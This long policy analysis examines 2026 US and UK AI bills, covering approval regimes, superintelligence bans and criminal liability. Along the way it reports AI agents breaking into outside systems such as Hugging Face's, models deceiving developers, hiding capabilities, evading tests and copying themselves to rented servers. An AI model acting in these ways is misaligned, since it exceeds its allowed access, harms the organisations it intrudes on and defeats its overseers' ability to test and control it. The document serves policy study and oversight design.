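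The bill bars the release of a system unless the developer has joined the programme and handed over what the department requested, but it doesn't require the system to meet any safety standard. A company could take part, get alarming results and still release the system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) therefore overstates the bill in describing it as keeping a system off the market until the system meets safety criteria.

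The bill is more useful for learning about the three risks. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system changing its safety rules without permission, pursuing goals its operators didn't intend, or subverting oversight or shutdown. It separately defines "scheming" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities. According to the Senate text, the Energy Department would have to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would analyse test results on self-replication and scheming, and recommend standards and licensing requirements.

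The department would have to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage this. It could consider nationalisation, in which the government would take over the technology. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI welcomes this as a sign that the senators take the danger seriously. But the department's proposals would only be advice, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry them out.

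Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December 2026, would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI companies, would provide the tests. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

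The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released on 2 December by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would give the government a larger role. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it as the strongest of the three recent proposals, partly because it would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended acts.

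The draft is also the only one of the three to directly address the speed of progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's technical centre for AI, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work. This could slow a company's progress toward superintelligence even if none of its models failed a test.

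Representative Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill in July. That version relied on disclosure and on independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. It also gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that a preliminary finding would be enough for a provisional order. Trahan's November revision keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

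| Bill | Who tests | What the government can block | Models used only inside the company | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, with outside evaluators | Release by a developer that doesn't take part | Developers must take part, but the ban covers only release | No clause overriding it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any release without approval | The approval requirement applies at release | Stronger laws survive |
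| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that are unacceptably dangerous | Evaluators test them before internal use | Stronger laws survive |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models | The July version allowed emergency orders against them | Stronger laws survive, weaker ones don't |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he dismissed the industry's calls for regulation in September and called the idea of AI destroying the world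 a "hoax". If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, overriding a veto would still take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer so far.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence includes a more drastic form of approval. Companies would have to suspend advanced AI work until a new federal department set safety requirements (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

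### Federal and state authority

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. AI companies have long wanted it to do so, because they would rather follow one set of rules than 50. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were considering a similar bargain, which would override state AI laws and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models.

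A federal law that overrides state ones can leave new gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with the laws of California and New York. The draft was broader in that it didn't require the harm from a catastrophic risk to come from a single incident, which would have helped where many copies each did a little damage. It also didn't require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. But its definition of such incidents left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls or monitoring. If Congress had passed the draft and overridden the state reporting rules, it would have removed the part of American law that most directly addresses covert operation.

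The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft for its broad preemption, but said in its commentary that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Trahan moved in that direction with a summary published on 19 November, under which federal law would be a minimum and states could keep stronger protections, Broadband Breakfast reports. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

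The dispute continued at a conference on 1 December, where Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that differing state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states have acted because Congress hasn't, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

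That division of labour makes sense for self-replication. One national office should decide whether to block a release, because a refusal in California would achieve little if the developer could release the same model from Texas. State and federal reporting duties and whistleblower protections can overlap without much trouble, and a state official might notice something a federal one missed.

### Weak tests and a stretched regulator

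Approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and models can behave better when they recognise a test. Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, rare behaviour is hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model tries to copy itself in fewer than one task in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 test runs without a single attempt (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). A model that passed this test and then handled a million tasks a day could still make hundreds of attempts daily.

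Weak tests aren't clearly a reason to reject an approval requirement, however, because companies already release models based on the same tests. An approval law can make the developer bear the uncertainty by requiring good evidence of safety before release. Such evidence may not exist for a superintelligent model, in which case a strict rule would amount to a ban. A lenient rule could be worse than none, because federal approval of an unsafe model would reassure its users.

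The regulator also needs people who can run the tests and judge the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a policy framework, criticises a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but couldn't block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so models would be evaluated before release only when CAISI had the staff and tools to finish in time. Removing the deadline would protect the public better, but a slow evaluation could then delay a harmless model for months.

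Private evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, but they have a conflict of interest if AI companies pay them. Anthropic's draft would allow such payments as long as they didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator could still worry about losing next year's contract. The June draft would have protected verification organisations from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, which would have given them less reason to be careful. The July version of the FRONTIER Act at least required Congress's audit office to report each year on how independent these organisations were from the industry.

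The SAFE AI Act avoids this conflict by using government evaluators, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. A new regulator needs some of that time to hire staff. But if algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 15 over those 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would make the wait less dangerous, because it would start almost immediately.

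### Rivals and newcomers

Opponents also fear that approval would slow American companies but not their foreign competitors. Trump predicted that strict regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China and better security for model weights, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). His approach depends on the export controls working. Lau and colleagues note that a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

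The length of the delay depends on how the regime works. GPT-5.6's 12-day delay is unlikely to have changed the balance between countries, and Anthropic has voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A year-long review could change that balance. The rivalry argument is also weaker for loss of control than for most risks, because a country gains little by being first to build a model that its own developers can't control.

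An approval regime could also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and test teams and may help to write the standards. In the previous Congress, a Senate bill on extreme AI risks stated that new requirements shouldn't keep out new entrants. The June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, which would spare most start-ups but also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing.

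A test costs little compared with the $100 million a company may have spent training a model. Waiting for approval is harder for a newcomer with a single product than for an established company, which can keep selling its older models. Fixed deadlines and a public testing service would help more than exempting small companies, whose models can also escape.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies worth at least $1 billion should need approval from Congress to operate, while smaller ones could get a charter from a new federal authority (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). This would be less likely to favour incumbents, but it would subject the biggest companies to a political vote.

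### Harm before release

A regulator that first examines a model when its developer wants to sell it may be too late to prevent harm, as it would have been with the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Longer or stricter testing could even increase the risk of harm before release, because evaluators have to give a model tools and reasons to misbehave to find out whether it will.

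Some proposals therefore move the checks earlier. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This goes well beyond the draft bill his company circulated in October. A government could also approve the place where tests happen. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and meet security standards before they start work. A similar rule could require a developer to have a secure sandbox before turning off a model's safeguards.

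Most of these approval powers would not apply to the quiet copy. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill it wouldn't count as a release, because the bill defines deployment as an act of the developer. Under the MONITOR Act the developer would not yet need approval. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have the best chance of noticing the copy, since they would already be working in the building, but the model could get out before they finished their first assessment. If the government then refused to approve the model, the original would stay off the market, but the copy would keep running on its rented server.

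## Bans on superintelligence and on steps towards it

In 2026 lawmakers in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence and some of the abilities and research that might lead to it. Neither bill has become law. Unlike an approval regime, which a company can satisfy by building a model that passes the government's tests, a ban applies whatever the test results.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

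Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any AI system with certain warning signs. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules.

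According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system counts as superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that outperformed people at most mental work would therefore be illegal even if it were harmless, and a specialised system for designing viruses might be illegal under the second test even if it could do little else.

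The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition during September. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their statement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Dropping "match" matters because the earlier wording would also have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which only has to equal human performance.

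The definition in Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on AI risk evaluation is harder to meet than Sanders and Casar's in one respect, because a system would need every feature listed. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes it as covering systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get round human control. The definition mainly determines what the Energy Department studies, so a mistake in it would do little harm compared with one in Sanders and Casar's, which could send somebody to prison.

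### The pause and the new department

The pause would cover AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's. While it lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released. The Standard reports that the pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

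That condition gives the president a lot of influence over how long the pause lasts. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty, and one who opposed it could shorten it by hiring quickly and approving weak rules. The ban on modifying covered systems could also reduce safety because, read literally, it would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw.

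The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year, and would probably have to lower it because more efficient algorithms could let companies keep making progress during the pause with smaller training runs. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a training run of just under 10^25 operations would, after one year, produce a model that would have needed nearly 6 × 10^25 operations when the pause began. After two years, the figure would be nearly 3.6 × 10^26.

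Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientific and technical advisers would support the department. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that officials could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

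Sanders and Casar would also have the department supervise the destruction of any illegally built superintelligence. This assumes that people could still destroy it, which is doubtful because the bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to disempower humanity.

### Warning signs and penalties in the American bill

The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes a company's internal use.

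The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and includes circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions a system deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, or helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Covert operation alone is therefore a ground for a ban, whereas California's reporting law also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

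People who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide says these penalties apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting without a company. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a forced dissolution that permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

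The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits the scale of the feared harm, but it fits enforcement less well. Inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, and a bomb needs a known amount of it. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need, and the amount keeps falling as algorithms improve.

### The British bill

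Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British kill switch amendment, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. The wording and section numbers below come from ControlAI's draft of May 2026, and the text Sobel introduced may differ.

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could do serious harm to British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The test is therefore whether the state could still stop the system, which is close to what people fear from a loss of control. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence.

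The law would also cover earlier stages of development, through three kinds of "precursor". The Home Secretary would have to list the examples below in regulations and could add others.

| Precursor | What the draft names | How the law would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from chips made mainly for AI | The government monitors who supplies and uses it |
| Skills | Cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, getting money, developing high-risk technology | Developers take prescribed precautions against improving them |
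| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Anyone who intentionally does it commits an offence |

The four skills do not include self-replication or hiding from human overseers. The manipulation skill includes deceiving people, but only to get them to do something that foreseeably causes serious harm to themselves or others, or that goes against public safety, public health or national security. A model that conceals its abilities from its developer would not normally meet that condition. The government could add both risks to the list without a new act, but Parliament would have to approve the additions.

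Self-replication overlaps with the listed skills, though. An AI system that copies itself to an outside server usually has to break into that server or pay for it. A developer that prevented its model from improving at cyberattacks and at getting money would also make self-replication harder.

### Offences and the presumption of risk

Section 7 of the draft would make it an offence to work intentionally on developing a superintelligence, or to help others do so. It would also be an offence to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. A company could not defend itself against the intentional offence by showing that it wanted to cure diseases, that it had followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a side effect of other research.

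To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that there was a substantial risk and that the defendant either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge wouldn't have. The draft makes the first part much easier to prove by presuming a substantial risk if the defendant's work led to a material improvement in one of the four skills, or was materially connected with such an improvement. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase.

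The second part is also easier to prove than usual. Since 2003 English courts have generally treated people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk, but under the draft a developer who never thought about the risk could be guilty. If the developer had also ignored the required precautions, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The required precautions would include filtering training data and making sure that training doesn't reward the four skills. A court judging recklessness would also consider any extra precautions the developer took, but it would give no credit for measures for managing a superintelligence after someone had built it, such as an off switch.

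An individual convicted of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, or of automating AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine if the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, this would mean up to £2 billion, and then about £2.7 million a day. The court would also have to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of relevant weights, data and hardware, including every copy of the model.

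Junior employees could be liable too, because the draft treats anyone who participates in an offence as having committed it. To use the draft's defence, they would have to show that they had not intended to take part, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. To encourage honesty about accidents, the Home Secretary would have to set up a self-reporting scheme and give immunity to whistleblowers who acted in good faith.

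The draft has two practical mistakes that Parliament could easily fix. Its offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the self-reporting scheme. The penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to section 13(7), which covers the government's own reviews, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence.

### Why superintelligence is hard to define in law

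A ban can define its target by what the finished system could do. This keeps ordinary research legal, but nobody can apply the definition with confidence until such a system exists. Under the British draft, a prosecutor would have to show that a model could defeat the police or the army. No responsible laboratory would test that directly, and a superintelligent model could deliberately fail any indirect test.

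Legislators can instead ban abilities that might precede superintelligence. These are testable today, but they also have ordinary uses. An AI agent that runs an online shop and earns enough to rent a server has one of the abilities named in the British draft, getting money. The draft's description of high-risk technology includes vehicles and robotic systems "capable of causing physical harm", so it might also cover a program that can design a delivery drone on its own.

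ControlAI's draft tries to manage this trade-off by treating the three precursors differently. It monitors resources, restricts skills and bans only accelerants. But section 7 undermines this arrangement by counting activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill as activities designed to help develop superintelligence. On a literal reading, this would include a security company deliberately training a model to break into computers to find its clients' weak points. Its directors could then face life imprisonment for intentionally helping to develop superintelligence, even if the company had no interest in building one.

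A prosecutor would be unlikely to bring that case, but a company can't rely on that when planning its research, and its lawyers would probably advise it to leave Britain. A clearer law would limit the offence to people who intended to build a superintelligence or ignored a serious risk of doing so. The rules on precautions would then cover improvements in individual skills.

The draft does include a useful way to test for hidden abilities. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and run their own tests on a model. The company could watch or record the tests only where it had to provide technical help. It could not keep the questions or detailed results, so it couldn't use them to train the next model. A model might still detect that it was being tested, but it would have less chance to learn what the tests look like.

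### GPT-6 Astra under the two bills

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the model would probably have been an illegal superintelligence under the sponsors' original wording.

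Under the later wording, the answer depends on which humans the model is compared with. Suppose officials divided mental work into 100 fields and found that a model did better than the average professional in 70 of them but better than the best expert in only 20. The model would exceed "human" performance in most fields if "human" meant the average professional, but not if it meant the best expert. The result would also depend on how officials drew up the list, since dividing mathematics into ten fields would favour a model that is good at mathematics.

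The other American test is whether Astra could destroy or disempower humanity. Nothing OpenAI or AISI has reported suggests that it could do so alone. Astra's deception and unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations matter more for the precursor ban, which lists both hacking and deceiving humans. Astra would probably be illegal under that ban, whether or not anyone considered it superintelligent.

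This is Reason's main objection to the bill. The sponsors' press release says current models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, leading companies already have systems that the bill would ban. The sponsors might accept this, since they want to stop dangerous abilities in existing models as well as future ones. But Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide tells users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that it wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both statements can be true even if the most capable models behind those services would have to change or disappear.

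Under the British definition, whether Astra counts as superintelligent depends on how strictly a court reads "circumvent". Given the name of the offence and the life sentence, a court would probably require an ability to defeat the authorities in general, and Astra would then be legal to operate. If the court instead used the ordinary sense of the word, a hacking model that damaged important networks while avoiding the police would have circumvented an authority, and some current models might already be superintelligent in law.

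Training Astra would have been legally riskier than operating it. If OpenAI had trained it in Britain and it was meaningfully better at cyberattacks than earlier models, the law would presume a substantial risk that the work could contribute to superintelligence. OpenAI would then have to rely on having considered that risk properly, and would also have to answer the claim that it had deliberately improved a precursor skill.

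### AI that builds AI

The abilities that both bills try to control could grow much faster if AI systems took over AI research. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a model helps build a better model, which then helps build an even better one. A ban on this process would be narrower than a ban on all advanced AI and would apply before anyone had built a superintelligence.

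Casar says his bill targets recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In November he called for a separate "skinny bill" on the subject, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Reason reports that he posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR published an estimate of progress at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

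When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill. Reason notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. Its operative wording bans systems with the *capacity* to "automate or greatly accelerate" research, so a company could break the law by owning a model that it never used for research. Doubling the speed of research might or might not count as greatly accelerating it. "Automate" has no minimum, so it could cover a program that runs a routine experiment overnight.

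The British draft is more precise because it regulates an activity. It covers work meant to enable AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". This research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data and designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or significantly influences the goals, designs or methods of the research without a human having specified or approved them before each important stage.

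A company could therefore stay within the law by having a person approve each stage. This would keep somebody informed, but the approval could become a formality. If AI agents proposed 1,000 experiments a day and an employee spent one minute on each, checking them would take almost 17 hours. The company would have to hire more reviewers, slow down, or let people approve plans they didn't understand.

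In the draft's section on the four precursor skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't prevent a system from counting as independent, but this rule applies only to that section. Extending it to automated research would close the most obvious loophole, though courts would still have to decide how much attention a real approval requires.

Lawmakers could also limit the speed of progress without banning a method. The draft SAFE AI Act would let federal officials restrict how fast a company's models improve. A speed limit would avoid arguments over whether a person or a machine had designed an experiment, but it would depend on measurements of AI progress. METR's work at Anthropic shows that even evaluators with inside access find these measurements hard to interpret.

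Any of these rules would be difficult to enforce, because automated research happens on a company's own computers and looks much like ordinary research to outsiders. An inspector could compare how many experiments the company ran with how many its staff could plausibly have planned. Employees would probably be a better source of information, which is one reason the British draft's immunity for whistleblowers is important.

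### The case for a ban

Sanders argues that companies that admit they may lose control of their technology should not be free to make it more powerful. His office cites incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of tests or accessed outside systems without permission. According to MeriTalk, it also cites the companies' statements that they would halt or pause development if it became hard to do safely, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model weakens that claim, but a voluntary delay doesn't bind its competitors.

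In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The remark is rhetorical, but his comparison with other industries has some force, because governments don't usually let a company decide how much danger to expose the public to.

Some people who build AI systems agree with the bill's sponsors. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and says that people shouldn't gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, who works as a software engineer at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thinks the most likely result of the present course is an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support makes it harder to dismiss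 the bill as a product of ignorance about AI, though it doesn't show how common their view is inside the companies.

The strongest reason for a ban is that if a superintelligence took control away from people, they might have no opportunity to amend the law afterwards. Most safety laws improve after accidents, as regulators learn what went wrong. The risk of losing that opportunity supports acting before the evidence is complete. Lawmakers would still have to decide which abilities to ban, and a badly chosen list could stop useful work without preventing a loss of control.

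### The case against

Reason objects that the American bill would punish companies for what their systems could do rather than for harm they had caused, and would imprison people for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The point about recklessness is less persuasive than the one about vague definitions, because the law already punishes recklessness when the potential harm is serious, as with dangerous driving. With vague definitions, though, an AI developer may not know which new ability "could lead to" superintelligence, whereas drivers can find out the speed limit.

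Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but did not endorse their ban, telling Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He also wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China, so the disagreement is partly about method.

President Trump objects to the aim of these bans. He told the United Nations in September that he would not hold back something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that his government would encourage superintelligence. He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. The order wouldn't change what either bill bans, because each defines its own terms, but it could make public debate about superintelligence more confusing.

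Trump also presents AI as a race with China in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A pause that bound only American companies could let Chinese companies catch up. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that the two countries could negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. His bill would make such an agreement official American policy but would start the domestic pause without waiting for one.

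A ban could also delay valuable inventions. Casar hopes AI will produce medical breakthroughs and says his bill would still allow them. That is plausible for specialised medical systems trained with less than 10^25 operations. It is less certain for general models that might speed up many sciences at once, and the loss would be greatest if such models turned out to be safe. The British draft does not accept these benefits as a defence, presumably because almost every AI company could claim them.

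The British government objected to a kill switch because people could still develop models elsewhere. The same objection applies to a British ban, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Under ControlAI's draft, a company could commit an offence if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain, even if the computers were in another country. The company could avoid this by moving its researchers abroad. The draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban, which partly answers the objection, but the British offences could take effect before one was agreed.

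### Prospects

The American bill is very unlikely to become law in its present form. It has been in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation and the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform since September. It will lapse in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda "on day 1" of the new Congress, but the party would still need Republican votes. Casar's narrower bill on self-improving AI has better prospects, because it could leave out the new department and the general pause. Some on the right also worry about superintelligence. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Sanders both attended a September conference on the subject. However, no text of the narrower bill has appeared, and a short bill would need a better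 definition than the one Casar has pointed to.

Sobel's bill is even less likely to pass, since the government has already rejected his milder proposal for a kill switch. Parts of the bill could still end up in other laws. The inspection power, for instance, doesn't require an agreed definition of superintelligence.

### The quiet copy under the two bans

The quiet copy's model deceived its developer, which is one of the American bill's warning signs, so the developer would possess a forbidden system even if the model was nowhere near superintelligent. The developer's managers could be guilty of recklessness if it had ignored earlier signs of deception. If they had no reason for suspicion, prison would be unlikely, though officials could order them to disable the model. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the ban on possession could also apply to the company renting out the server once that company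 knew what was running there.

Under the British draft, neither the copying nor the hiding would count as a precursor skill, but renting the server might, because the precursor skill of getting money includes independently controlling enough money or credit to acquire infrastructure. If an expert concluded that the developer's training had meaningfully improved this skill, the law would presume a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence. The developer could then face prosecution because its model had paid for a server, even though making an unauthorised copy and hiding it are much clearer signs of danger.

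## Liability and criminal law when no human chose the act

The proposed bans would punish people for building or keeping a dangerous AI system, whereas existing criminal law mostly punishes people for acts such as breaking into a computer. According to the legal journal Just Security, a prosecutor generally has to prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. When an AI agent breaks into a computer unasked, no court can convict the agent, and the people who built it may never have wanted the break-in to happen.

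Civil law is more flexible, because people can often recover money for harm that nobody intended. But they must have suffered a loss, and they usually have to show that someone was careless or that a product was defective.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and either obtain information from it or recklessly cause damage. A human who did what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face would probably have broken this law, according to the British law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

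Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a possible case against OpenAI under the recklessness provision, because it gave capable models hacking tasks, turned off their safeguards and left them a link to the outside world. But the provision requires recklessness only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack the targets in the test, and nothing suggests that it wanted them to enter Hugging Face's servers.

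A case against Anthropic would be harder. Its models broke into three organisations after a configuration mistake left some test environments connected to the internet. The company had told the models they had no internet access. It found the intrusions when it reviewed its own records, and two of the three victims hadn't noticed them.

The closest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program, or "worm", in 1988. It spread across university, government and military computers and caused far more disruption than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he hadn't meant to do damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, calls the worm another experiment that escaped the lab and asks how OpenAI's case is different. One answer is that Morris deliberately released his program onto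 other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried, however badly, to keep its agents in a sandbox.

An August 2026 ruling makes it easier to treat an agent's access as its operator's. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that the federal appeals court for California read "whoever" to mean a person. The court therefore treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person accessing Amazon's site. Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's.

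OpenAI was running its agents itself, with no outside user. If the agents were tools, the access was arguably OpenAI's, but calling them tools doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the access. The court also said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, so another court could treat a more independent agent differently.

A company can commit a federal crime through its employees if they act within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. An AI agent isn't an employee, so a prosecutor would have to find a human with the required intent. Courts sometimes combine what several employees knew, but they are much more reluctant to attribute to the company an intent that no single employee had.

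Victims can also sue under the CFAA, though they usually need losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Investigating an intrusion can easily cost that much. However, the act bars claims for the negligent design of software, and a developer could argue that this covers a badly trained model.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order affects which cases prosecutors pursue but not what they have to prove. LawAI thinks the argument that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers these incidents is reasonable enough for prosecutors to test in court. A test case would at least show Congress where the law falls short.

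### Proposals to cover reckless developers

LawAI also wants Congress to amend the CFAA to explicitly cover developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents. Prosecutors would then have to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ran the agent anyway, but not that anyone wanted the agent to enter a particular computer.

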